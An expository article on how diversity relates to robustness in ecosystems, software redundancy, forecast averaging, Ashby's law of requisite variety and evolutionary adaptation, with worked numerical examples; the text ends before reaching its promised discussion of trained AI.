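# Diversity and robustness in complex adaptive systems: the evidence from ecology, evolution and networks, and how far it applies to trained AI

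## What diversity and robustness mean, and what is being claimed

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that change their behaviour or their make-up in response to conditions. Ecosystems and economies are the usual examples. People who study these systems often claim that a system must be diverse to be robust. Robustness here means that a named function continues under a named disturbance. Ecologists have argued about the link between diversity and stability since the early 1950s, as *Stability in plant–pollinator communities across organizational levels* recounts. Writers on finance, supply chains, city planning and artificial intelligence have since taken up the question. Much of the disagreement depends on how people define diversity and robustness.

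Two farmers have neighbouring wheat fields. One sows a single variety and the other sows an even mixture of five. Then a new strain of rust fungus arrives that can infect some varieties but not others. If it can infect the single variety, the first farmer may lose nearly everything, because every plant is susceptible and each sick plant sheds spores on its neighbours. If it can infect two of the five varieties, the second farmer loses at most about two fifths of the plants, and the healthy ones may grow into some of the gaps.

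But a mixture can easily do no better than a single crop, or even do worse. If breeders gave all five varieties the same resistance gene and the new strain overcomes it, the mixture fails as completely as the single crop. The uniform field does better than the mixed one if the first farmer happened to pick a variety that the fungus cannot infect.

The first field is a monoculture, a population whose members are so alike that one cause can make most of them fail. When all five varieties share a defeated gene, their failures are correlated, meaning they fail together more often than they would by chance, given their separate failure rates. "Diverse" is harder to define, because the mixture with the shared gene contains five varieties that are all alike in the gene that mattered.

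### Kinds of diversity

Scott Page's *Diversity and Complexity* (2011) gives the most general typology, distinguishing variation within a type, diversity of types, and differences in configuration. His examples, quoted in D'Agostino's (2011) review, are the lengths of finches' beaks, the different stores in a mall, and the different connections between atoms in a molecule. In the wheat field, variation within a type would be differences in height among plants of one variety. Diversity of types is the number of varieties, and configuration is how the farmer lays them out. Five varieties in large blocks have the same diversity of types as the same five in alternating rows, but a fungus may spread through them quite differently.

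What counts as a type depends on the question, so simply counting types can mislead. *Book review and policy discussion*, an online review of Page's book, repeats his example of a sweet shop, which can be said to sell one type of good or thousands. The five wheat varieties that share one resistance gene are five types by baking quality but one type by disease resistance.

Ecologists have tried to do better by studying functional diversity, which means differences in what the parts of a system do. They usually measure it through traits such as body size or rooting depth. On a coral reef, some animals build the reef, others graze algae off it, and others hunt the grazers. Redundancy means that several parts can perform the same function. If fishing removes one species of grazing fish, other grazers can still keep the algae down, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Diversity is essential for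 resilience to thrive* explains.

Response diversity is a narrower idea, and probably the most useful one for robustness. Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003), in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, defined it as the diversity of responses to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. Walker, Crépin and colleagues give another reef example in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*. Sea urchins and small territorial fish graze one patch of reef, while schools of larger fish graze over a much wider area. If a local storm kills the less mobile grazers, the larger fish continue grazing.

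A group of species can be redundant without having response diversity. Suppose two grasses each supply 50 units of fodder to the same cattle, and a drought halves both, so the pasture yields 50 units instead of 100. The second grass is a backup against some threats, such as an insect that eats only the first, but it gives no special protection against drought. If the second grass is instead a deep-rooted one that spreads when its neighbour shrinks, the drought might cut the first to 25 units while the second rises to 65, and the pasture yields 90. Both pastures have two species that supply fodder, but only the latter has response diversity to drought. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* makes the same distinction. It classes a functional group as redundant with low response diversity when all its members have similar traits and interact with their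 environment at the same scale, because they will probably respond alike.

*Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* measures response diversity with two scores. One is 0 when every species responds in the same direction and 1 when the largest loss equals the largest gain. A community in which one species collapses and another declines only slightly therefore scores 0, even though the second species would be an excellent backup. The other score measures how dissimilar the responses are, so it can detect such differences.

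Responses that appear varied can still fail together. Walker and colleagues describe small-scale fishers who start selling and repairing fishing gear as a hedge against poor catches. If the fish stock collapses, the gear business fails too. They call this false response diversity, and it has the same structure as the five varieties with one gene.

*The illusion of functional stability* compares groups of functionally redundant microbes in a reservoir, a stream, sewage and treatment plants, using data on which genes the microbes were expressing. Response diversity fell along the gradient from natural to engineered waters. Groups with more varied responses also showed more asynchrony, meaning that some species reduced gene expression while others increased it. Both measures come from the same data, which may partly explain why they agree. The decline along the gradient is more informative,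 because all the groups count as redundant.

Ecologists still disagree about these terms. Eisenhauer and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsidering functional redundancy in biodiversity research*, doubt that species which coexist for long are redundant at all. They note that earlier syntheses, which found strong support for redundancy, drew mainly on short experiments, and that the effects of biodiversity grew in longer ones. Fischer and de Bello (2023), in *On the uniqueness of functional redundancy*, concede that the concept is puzzling and hard to quantify but defend it as a real dimension of biodiversity. Ross and colleagues surveyed 69 researchers who work on response diversity, and the respondents disagreed on whether it belongs to species, individuals or genes, whether it concerns one specific driver or any possible future change, and which aspect of stability it should affect (Response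 Diversity Network, *Expert led priorities*, 2026).

### Robust in what respect?

To call a system robust is to leave four things open: which function, which disturbance, which level and what time span.

The choice of disturbance matters because protection against one kind tends not to protect against others. Walker and colleagues give the example of the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021. A wider canal would help against another grounding but not against a war. They also cite a result from control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems, that a design which copes better with disturbances in one range of frequencies must become more fragile to those in another.

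Diversity and robustness can also differ between a system and its parts. In the mixed wheat field, individual plants die and a whole variety may vanish while the field still yields grain, so the field can be robust though many of its plants are not. Diversity within each part can also coexist with a loss of diversity across the system. According to Walker and colleagues, individual banks diversified to cope with uncertainty before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but many used similar risk models, so the sector as a whole lost response diversity. A regulator inspecting one bank at a time would have missed this loss because each bank looked diversified.

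In *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that showed such a split. They cut turf from 39 German grassland plots, quartered each piece, and planted the 156 quarters in a common garden under four regimes of mowing and fertiliser. They used field records from 150 plots to estimate how 96 plant species fare as land use intensifies, and used this to score each quarter's response diversity at the start. Two years later, the turf with higher scores had changed less in greenness, a spectral proxy for plant productivity. It had also lost more species without replacing them, whereas in low-scoring turf new species more often replaced the lost ones.

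The more diverse turf was more stable in its productivity, but not in which species it contained. Two details limit the finding. Greenness levels off in dense vegetation, so it registers losses better than gains, which is tolerable here because Pitzer and colleagues were looking for losses. Response diversity also had no significant relation to the total change in species' abundances, though it did predict the kind of change, loss rather than replacement.

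Even with function, disturbance and level fixed, "keeps going" can mean several things. Resistance is how little a function changes while a disturbance acts. Recovery is how fast or how fully the function returns afterwards. Some authors call this resilience, but others use that word for robustness in general. Temporal stability is the mean of a function over time divided by its standard deviation. *Accounting for effects of growth rate when measuring ecological stability* (Mentges, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measures resistance as the amount just after the disturbance divided by the amount before it, and recovery as the amount long afterwards divided by the amount before. The three invented pastures below are scored this way, with a drought in year 2 and year 6 as "long afterwards".

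| Pasture | Yield in years 1 to 6 | Resistance | Recovery | Temporal stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing shrubs | 100, 80, 80, 81, 81, 82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 11.7 |
| Fast-growing grass | 100, 30, 80, 100, 100, 100 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| Riverside meadow | 100, 98, 140, 60, 102, 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4.3 |

The drought barely affects the shrubs, but they never recover from it. The grass collapses and then recovers completely. The meadow has nearly perfect scores for the drought, but its yield still varies widely because of floods in years 3 and 4. None of the three is the most robust by every measure. The comparison also depends on the time span. Someone who began recording in year 4 would see the grass yield exactly 100 every year and would judge it the steadiest of the three.

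Measures of stability are also only loosely related in real systems. *Multidimensional responses of grassland stability to eutrophication* compares five such measures. Under ordinary conditions, only four of the ten pairs were significantly correlated for plant biomass, and only two for the number of species. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast seasonal growth promotes regional stability by strengthening local temporal stability*, found a persistent trade-off between resistance and recovery in satellite data on Inner Mongolian grassland from 2000 to 2018. Part of this trade-off may come from their formulas rather than the plants. The formula for resistance divides by the size of the drop in a drought year, while the formula for recovery has the same drop in the numerator, so a large drop lowers the resistance score and raises the recovery score.

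Growth rate causes a similar problem. Mentges and colleagues simulated two species that differed only in how fast they grow and gave both the same shocks. The faster-growing species scored higher on every measure, even resistance, because it had partly regrown before the first sample. So if a pond recovers in days and a forest in centuries, that may not mean microbes are more robust than trees.

Robustness is not always desirable. A diverse virus population in a patient is robust against drugs, which is bad for the patient. A drug suppresses most of the variants, but one that happens to carry a resistance mutation survives, and its descendants rebuild the population. Walker and colleagues point out more generally that response diversity can maintain an undesirable state as well as a desirable one.

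### Three claims that often travel together

Three claims about diversity and robustness need different evidence: that diversity is necessary for robustness, that it usually helps, and that more of it is always better. A single uniform system that stays robust against a disturbance refutes the claim of necessity for that disturbance. The farmer with the lucky variety is already such a case for this fungus. The claim that diversity usually helps can still be true if such farmers are a minority. The claim that more is always better is false if a single addition makes things worse, even when some diversity is indispensable.

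Resilience researchers use the strongest language. Elmqvist and colleagues write that response diversity "is critical to resilience", though they say more cautiously that biological diversity "appears to enhance" it. Walker and colleagues extend the point from ecology to any complex system. The Stockholm Resilience Centre calls diversity essential in the title of its text, and applies this to institutions and cultures as well as species. But the Centre also warns that redundancy weakens resilience when responses are too similar, and gives the example of overlapping management bodies with conflicting rules. This is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that more is better. In a 2023 paper, Eisenhauer and colleagues draw on ecological theory to propose a link between heterogeneity, diversity and performance that would hold broadly across systems, disciplines and sectors (abstract in The Jena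 Experiment's *New publication from Eisenhauer et al. in National Science Review*).

Page's version is more qualified than its reputation. According to his publisher's summary, diversity underpins system-level robustness, and two of his chapter titles refer to its "inescapable benefits". But according to the same summary, diversity also supplies the outliers that fuel tipping points. Page also argues, in a passage quoted in *Book review and policy discussion*, that there is an optimal level of variation for a given rate of disturbance, which is enough to rule out the third claim. John Holland, the computer scientist who helped found the study of complex adaptive systems, listed diversity among their basic properties in *Hidden Order* (1995), but it does not follow that a less diverse system would fail.

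### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can show that diversity must protect or harm a system under certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold in a given field or market. Experiments can show cause, because the researcher decides which plots get one variety and which get five, but most are small and short, and their results are specific to the species and disturbance the researcher chose. Field observation covers real disturbances at full size, but causes are harder to separate because a diverse meadow, for example, may also have better soil. *Book review and policy discussion* also reports Page's point that the diversity observed in a system has already survived some form of selection, so the systems available for study are not a fair sample of those that might have existed. Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies, can show whether an effect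 recurs across places and species and how much it varies. However, flaws in the original studies carry over into the pooled result, and Mentges and colleagues warn that meta-analysis may treat measures of stability as one quantity when they mean very different things for a microbe and a tree.

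## Averaging and backup: the mathematics of independent failure

The simplest theory of diversity concerns parts that don't affect one another. Such parts can protect a system by averaging, when their fluctuations partly cancel in the total, or by backup, when some keep working after others fail. Both depend on how strongly the parts vary or fail together. Parts that interact can also destabilise one another, and analysing that requires different mathematics.

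### Averaging

A farmer has n fields, and the yield of each varies from year to year with the same variance s². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) The yields of any two fields have correlation r, which is 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of r·s². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean yield divides its variance by n²:

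Variance of the mean = (1/n²)(n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²) = (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the fields are uncorrelated, the variance is s²/n, so twenty fields have a twentieth of the variance of one. If they are perfectly correlated, the variance is s² however many fields there are. The formula can also be written as r·s² + (1 − r)s²/n. The second term shrinks towards zero as the farmer adds fields, but the first does not depend on n, so when r is positive the variance can never fall below r·s².

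The effective number is the number of independent parts that would give the same protection. For averaging n parts with correlation r, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Twenty fields with a correlation of 0.3 give an effective number of 20/6.7, or about 3, and adding more fields at that correlation can't raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

| Correlation | 2 parts | 5 parts | 20 parts | 100 parts | Upper limit |
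|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Once a system has a few parts, lowering the correlation between them helps far more than adding parts. If the farmer's twenty fields have a correlation of 0.3, buying eighty more adds the equivalent of only about 0.3 independent fields. Lowering the correlation to 0.1, perhaps by sowing crops that suffer from different weather, adds the equivalent of almost four. Temporal stability improves more slowly than the table suggests because it depends on the standard deviation, so three effective fields make the mean yield only about 1.7 times as steady as one field.

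Negative correlation reduces the variance of the mean more than independence does, but large groups can't have much of it. Because the variance of the mean cannot be negative, the average correlation r among n fields cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). Two fields can have a correlation of −1 and offset each other perfectly, but the average correlation among twenty fields can't go below about −0.05, since two fields that both move opposite to a third tend to move together.

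### The portfolio effect

Ecologists call the gain from averaging the portfolio effect, after the investor who spreads money over many shares. Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998) argued in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* that ecologists had often overlooked it. Most studies that linked diversity to stability had measured how much a total, such as the biomass of a whole meadow, varied over time. They wrote that stability measured this way "will essentially always rise with species diversity", even if the species barely interact. They fitted a simple simulation to a grassland community that David Tilman had studied, and concluded that averaging might explain a substantial part of the link between diversity and stability there. They proposed averaging as a baseline to which ecologists could add the effects of interactions between species.

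The size of the effect depends on how evenly the species share the total as well as on their correlations, as Doak and colleagues note. Suppose ten species in a meadow fluctuate independently, each in proportion to its biomass, and one supplies 91% of the total while the other nine supply 1% each. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or about 1.2. If all ten species had equal shares, the effective number would be 10, even though the species count would be the same.

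"Inevitability" also depends on an assumption about small populations. If a meadow can hold only a fixed total biomass M, each new species leaves less room for the rest, and small populations may fluctuate more relative to their size than large ones. Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, recount that Doak and colleagues and, in the same year, Tilman, Lehman and Bristow analysed this using the relationship between a population's mean and its variance. Suppose a population of mean size m has variance c·m^z, where c and z are constants, and n species that fluctuate independently share M equally. The variance of their total biomass is then n·c·(M/n)^z = c·M^z·n^(1 − z).

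If z is 2, each population fluctuates in proportion to its size, and the variance of the total falls as 1/n. If z is 1, the number of species has no effect on the variance of the total. This happens, for example, when the only variation comes from individual plants living or dying independently by chance, because that variance then depends on the number of plants, not the number of species. If z is below 1, extra species make the total less steady. So the portfolio effect is inevitable only when z is above 1.

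*Functional trait effects on ecosystem stability* (De Bello, Lavorel and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where species fluctuate independently. It treats gains from negative correlation separately, as compensation between species.

### The insurance hypothesis

*Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (Yachi and Loreau, 1999) formalised the older intuition that having many species insures a community, because some will function when others fail. In the model, each species has a productivity between 0 and 1 that varies randomly over time. Yachi and Loreau drew communities at random from a pool of species and compared two extreme rules for determining the productivity of the whole community.

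Under the first rule, "equivalence", total productivity is the average of the species' productivities. If the species respond independently, its variance falls as their number grows, as in the farmer's fields, but the mean stays the same. Under the second rule, "dominance", competition is so strong that total productivity at any moment equals that of the most productive species, so diversity also raises the mean. Yachi and Loreau call the fall in variance the buffering effect and the rise in the mean the performance-enhancing effect.

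If species respond independently and every productivity between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a single species has a mean productivity of 0.5 and a variance of 0.083. With ten species under equivalence, where the community's productivity is the average across species, the mean is still 0.5 but the variance falls to about 0.008. With ten species under dominance, where the most productive species sets the community's productivity, the variance is about 0.007 and the mean rises to 0.91. If all the species respond identically, adding species neither lowers the variance nor raises the mean under either rule.

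Buffering therefore needs only asynchrony, whatever its source, while the rise in the mean also needs a mechanism that shifts production towards whichever species suits the present conditions. Under the dominance rule, this shift is instant. In a real meadow the better species takes time to spread, and conditions may change again before it does, so the rule probably overstates the gain. Yachi and Loreau expect real communities to lie between the two rules. They also point out that, under dominance, species that are always less productive than another add nothing, however many there are.

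The model implies that steady productivity is poor evidence that a community has plenty of backup species left. If each species switches at random between full productivity and none, with equal chances, then the chance that at least one of ten independent species is at full productivity is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 0.999. A community that begins with 100 such species could lose 90 of them with almost no visible effect and then decline abruptly. If species vary little over time, productivity declines gradually instead. Yachi and Loreau suggest that temperate ecosystems may resemble the first case and some tropical ones the second.

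### Asynchrony of responses and asynchrony of abundances

In the models so far, species don't compete except through a rule about the total. Loreau and de Mazancourt put competition in explicitly. Each species in their model grows towards a limit, competitors hold it back, and two kinds of chance disturb it: changes in the environment, and random births and deaths. For a community of S species with identical parameters but different responses to the environment, they derive

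CV² = (φ·E + D/N) / (g(2 − g))

CV is the coefficient of variation of total biomass, the inverse of its temporal stability. E is the variance due to the environment, D the variance due to random births and deaths, N the mean total biomass, and g the species' maximum growth rate. The synchrony of the species' responses to the environment, φ, equals (1 + (S − 1)r)/S, where r is now the average correlation between those responses. Since φ is 1 divided by the effective number, the farmer's formula also holds in a model with competition.

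Loreau and de Mazancourt find that competition between species generally doesn't stabilise their total biomass. Many ecologists had expected it to, because one species grows when its rival shrinks. In one simulated pair of species without competition, the two biomasses had a correlation of 0.02 and the CV of their total was 0.028. Strong competition lowered the correlation to −0.74, but the CV rose to 0.043. Competition made the two species offset each other more, but it also made each of them fluctuate more. In communities of identical competitors, these two effects cancel exactly. Competition also lowers total biomass, which increases the relative effect of random births and deaths, so the total becomes less stable overall.

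Their formula uses the correlation between species' responses to the environment, such as the immediate effect of a dry spring on each species' growth. A correlation between abundances also reflects the effects of competition. An observer who sees two populations alternate cannot conclude that the pair is well protected without knowing how much each would have varied alone.

Two other mechanisms can help. Species may recover from disturbances at different speeds, though Loreau and de Mazancourt find that this seldom makes a community more stable than one in which all species recover at the same, intermediate speed. Weaker competition may also let a mixture produce more in total, which Tilman (1999) called overyielding. Random births and deaths have less relative effect on a larger total, so this matters most in small plots, which most experiments use.

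The formula holds only for small fluctuations around an equilibrium and for species on one level of the food web. When the species have different parameters, Loreau and de Mazancourt solve the model only for two species and rely on simulations for more. In those simulations, competition was often stabilising when it was weak and species were few, but became destabilising as competition strengthened or the number of species grew.

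### Any part or every part

Yields add up, but many functions either work or fail, and their reliability depends on how many parts must work. A mine that floods only if all five of its pumps fail is an any-part system. A car factory that buys a different component from each of five suppliers is an every-part system, because it stops if any one supplier fails to deliver. A committee of five that decides by majority lies between the two.

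Suppose that each of the five parts fails on 10% of occasions.

| System fails if | Failures independent | All fail on the same occasions | Never two on the same occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five parts fail | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0 |
| three or more fail | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0 |
| at least one part fails | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average number of failures per occasion is 0.5 in every cell. Correlation only changes how they are distributed. If the suppliers all ship through the same port, a strike stops all five deliveries at once, but one missing delivery would have stopped the factory anyway, so the other four do no further harm. If the suppliers fail independently, the same number of failures is spread over many more days, and the factory stops four times as often. Diversity that makes failures independent therefore harms systems like the factory but greatly helps systems like the mine.

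A system can fail in one way only if all its parts fail, and in another way if any one part fails. Suppose five smoke detectors are wired so that any one can sound the alarm, and each misses 10% of fires and gives a false alarm in 10% of months. If the detectors have different designs and their errors are independent, all five will miss only one fire in 100,000, but there will be a false alarm in 41% of months. Five identical detectors that always erred together would miss 10% of fires but give a false alarm in only 10% of months.

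### Why parts built independently still fail together

If parts failed independently, engineers could build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable parts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call such statements "largely mathematical curiosities", because complete independence rarely if ever occurs. Copies of one program do not fail independently, because they share its design faults and will fail on the same inputs. Copies can still help if their circumstances differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular machine states, and the two machines were rarely in the same state.

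The natural remedy for shared design faults is to have separate teams write separate versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even that does not give independent failures. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write a program to the same specification. For each input, a certain proportion of them would write a version that fails on it. Call this proportion the input's difficulty, d. Now pick two programmers at random who have never met. On any given input, the chance that both their versions fail is d². Averaged over all the inputs that users supply, it is

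Chance that both fail = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

Independence would give only the first term, so the versions are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. In the same way, two students who never confer will still tend to get the same exam questions wrong, because some questions are harder than others.

Suppose 10% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1, meaning each version has a 10% chance of failing on them, and the rest never cause a failure. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, both versions would fail on 0.01% of inputs. The actual rate is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, which is ten times as high. If the first version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version has a 10% chance of failing rather than 1%.

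The gap widens with more versions. Five versions all fail on 0.1 × 0.1⁵ of inputs, or one in a million. If their failures were independent, they would all fail on one in ten billion. The correlation between any two versions' failures is only 0.09. By the averaging formula, five such versions are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones, but for protection against all failing at once they are equivalent to exactly 3, because 0.01³ is one in a million. The effective number depends on the kind of failure, so a pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine the chance that all versions fail. Eckhardt and Lee objected on similar grounds to earlier models that relied on a single correlation coefficient.

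They calculated failure rates for systems that take a majority vote. They had no data on difficulty, so they invented a distribution that seemed reasonable, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and no input on which more than 10% of versions fail. With this distribution, using five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the versions failed independently, the cut would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

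Voting can also raise the failure rate. Suppose that 60% of versions fail on each input in a particular 1%, and that none fail on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.6% of inputs on average. The majority is wrong on 0.65% with three versions and 0.68% with five. The rate approaches 1% as versions are added, because the majority of a large group is nearly always wrong on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee show that a majority vote does at least as well on average as a single version if no input causes more than half of versions to fail. A low average failure rate, such as the 0.6% here, does not guarantee this. In another of their invented cases, seven versions do better than either fewer or more.

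Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or algorithms. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and for one version made by method A and one by method B,

Chance that both fail = (mean of d for A) × (mean of d for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, versions built by different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would. If one tenth of the inputs are hard for method A and a different tenth are hard for method B, the two versions never fail together. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood reached the same conclusion for a similar model of hardware, where forced diversity can in theory do better than independent failure. But the benefit depends on whether the methods have different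 hard inputs, and some problems may be hard for any method. It also depends on the kind of system. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate diversity for certain any-part systems, but for systems that need two of three versions to work, they found no simple rule with conditions that can be checked in practice.

Testing can make the failures of different versions dependent, even if they were nearly independent at first. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Take again the two versions with the same hard tenth of inputs, and suppose that testing a version on an input removes any fault there. The teams could share one set of tests, which is cheaper and looks fairer. If those tests cover half of the hard inputs, each version's failure rate falls from 1% to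 0.5%, and the chance that both fail falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the teams instead test on opposite halves, each version improves by the same amount, and the two can no longer fail together.

Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements. Such errors would reach every version.

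### The error of an average

A different piece of mathematics often appears in support of diversity, and it concerns estimates. Several forecasters estimate an unknown quantity and someone averages their answers. Then

Squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − spread

where spread is the mean squared distance of the individual estimates from their own average. Krogh and Vedelsby published the identity in 1995 for ensembles of neural networks, that is, several trained networks whose outputs a user combines into one answer. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem. The proof is short. Each forecaster's error is the distance from the estimate to the group average plus the distance from the group average to the truth. Square this sum and average it over the forecasters. The cross term vanishes because the distances from the group average sum to zero, and what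 remains is the spread plus the squared error of the average.

Since spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts. The five invented pairs of forecasts below, for a quantity whose true value is 50, show why more spread does not necessarily mean less error.

| Forecasts | Average | Mean individual squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
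|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 and 44 | 44 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 44 and 56 | 50 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 44 and 60 | 52 | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| 34 and 70 | 52 | 328 | 324 | 4 |
| 44 and 80 | 62 | 468 | 324 | 144 |

From the first pair to the second, spread rises while individual error stays the same, and the average becomes perfect. From the third to the fourth, spread rises fivefold, but the average is no better because individual error rises by the same amount as the spread. The last pair has a large spread, but its average has four times the squared error of the average from two forecasters who agree on 44, and is also worse than the better of its own two forecasts. The identity holds exactly in every row, but it does not determine how adding spread affects individual error, and changing the forecasts usually alters both.

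The formula for the farmer's fields makes the condition precise. Suppose the forecasters are right on average, and their errors have variance s² and pairwise correlation r. The expected individual squared error is s², and the expected spread is s²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n. Subtracting the spread from the individual error gives the expected squared error of the group average, (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the variance of a mean, as it was for the fields. Lowering r increases the spread and reduces the group's error, whereas raising s² increases both. A bias that all the forecasters share does not affect the spread. If every forecaster is 10 units too high on average, the group average will also be 10 units too high on average, however many forecasters join and however much they differ.

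## When variety is strictly required: control, selection and problem solving

Averaging and backup make a system steadier, but a single part that never fails needs neither. People who call diversity a prerequisite for robustness often rely on other results from cybernetics, evolutionary theory and the study of problem solving. In some of these results, a system without variety must fail at its task. The kind of variety required differs between results, and a system with plenty of one kind may have none of another.

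### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The best-known result comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response the regulator can make. The regulator sees the disturbance and then picks a response. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always responds in the same way gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

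Suppose a table has a row for each of 12 disturbances and a column for each of 4 responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator can then produce any given outcome for at most four disturbances, so covering all 12 takes at least 12/4 = 3 different outcomes. The law of requisite variety is the general rule that with r disturbances and c responses, the minimum is r/c.

Suppose a grower wants to keep a greenhouse at 12 degrees. The temperature outside is a whole number from 1 to 12, and the heater has four settings, each of which adds a fixed number of degrees. If the settings add 0, 3, 6 and 9 degrees, the grower can always bring the greenhouse to 10, 11 or 12 degrees. Three is the fewest temperatures possible with four settings, and holding the greenhouse at exactly 12 would take twelve settings. A heater that adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees can also limit the greenhouse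 to three temperatures, but they are 4, 8 and 12. Ashby's law sets a minimum only on the number of different outcomes, so both heaters reach it, even though the second leaves the plants at 4 degrees on the coldest days.

Ashby also proves a version that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the outcomes cannot be lower than the entropy of the disturbances minus the information that the response carries about the disturbance. Twelve equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3.58 bits. Four possible responses can carry at most 2 bits, which leaves at least 1.58 bits, the entropy of three equally likely outcomes. Varied responses help a regulator only if it matches them to the disturbance. If the grower picked settings at random, the responses would be just as varied but would carry no information about the weather, and the entropy of the outcomes could not fall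 below 3.58 bits.

The minimum is lower if the surroundings absorb some of the disturbance. Ashby extends the law to tables in which each outcome appears k times in a column, which divides the minimum by k. If thick insulation made pairs of outside temperatures produce the same inside temperature, k would be 2, and four settings might be enough to hold the greenhouse to two temperatures. With enough insulation, one setting would do. Ashby points out that the law is about possible arrangements in a table and "owes nothing to experiment". Whether the table for a real greenhouse or economy meets his condition is an empirical question.

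The law requires variety in the regulator's responses, and a single versatile agent can supply it. In one of Ashby's examples, a press photographer has twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, so the camera needs at least twenty settings. One camera with twenty settings meets this requirement, and so do twenty cameras with a different setting each, provided that the photographer picks the right one each time. The law does not address the risk that the single camera breaks. It therefore does not support the claim that a population must be diverse, unless no single member can make all the necessary responses.

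### Heritable variation

Adaptation by natural selection does require differences between individuals. Breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation, which Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, give as

Change in the mean of a trait = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the mean of the trait among the individuals that survive to breed minus its mean before selection. The heritability, h², is the genetic variance of the trait divided by its total variance. (Genetic variance here means only the part due to the separate, additive effects of genes, which offspring reliably inherit.)

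Suppose a population of finches has an average beak length of 10 mm, and a drought kills many of them, leaving survivors that average 11 mm. If the heritability is 0.6, the next generation will average 10.6 mm. But if the finches are clones whose beaks differ only because some were better fed as chicks, the heritability is zero, and the survivors' offspring will average 10 mm again. Selection cannot change the average beak length of these clones from one generation to the next, however harsh the drought.

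The variation must be heritable and in the trait under selection. If selection acts on beak length, finches that vary only in colour can adapt no better than the clones. When several traits are under selection, they must also vary in the favoured combination. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that a population is least able to keep up with its environment when it has little genetic variation for that combination.

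A population without heritable variation can also evolve eventually, because mutation supplies new variation. Meanwhile, individuals may adjust without genetic change, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Great tits, for example, time their egg-laying by the spring temperature. In models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, useful plasticity lets a population survive faster environmental change because less genetic change is needed. But plasticity has limits, and according to a study they describe, even mild warming could push one Dutch population of great tits close to the fastest change it can sustain.

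### How much variation a moving target requires

Lynch and Lande (1993) and Bürger and Lynch (1995) studied how much heritable variation a population needs when the best value of a trait moves steadily, as the best flowering date might in a warming climate. The best value moves by k each generation, and the trait has genetic variance g. V is the width of selection, so when V is large, individuals some way from the best value still survive fairly well. Bürger and Krall, who review the model, scale the trait so that its non-genetic variance is 1.

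Each generation, selection moves the population's mean by a fraction g/(V + g) of its distance from the best value. At first this is less than k and the population falls behind, but the further behind it is, the faster it moves. The distance settles when the two speeds are equal:

Lag = k(V + g)/g, or about kV/g when g is much smaller than V

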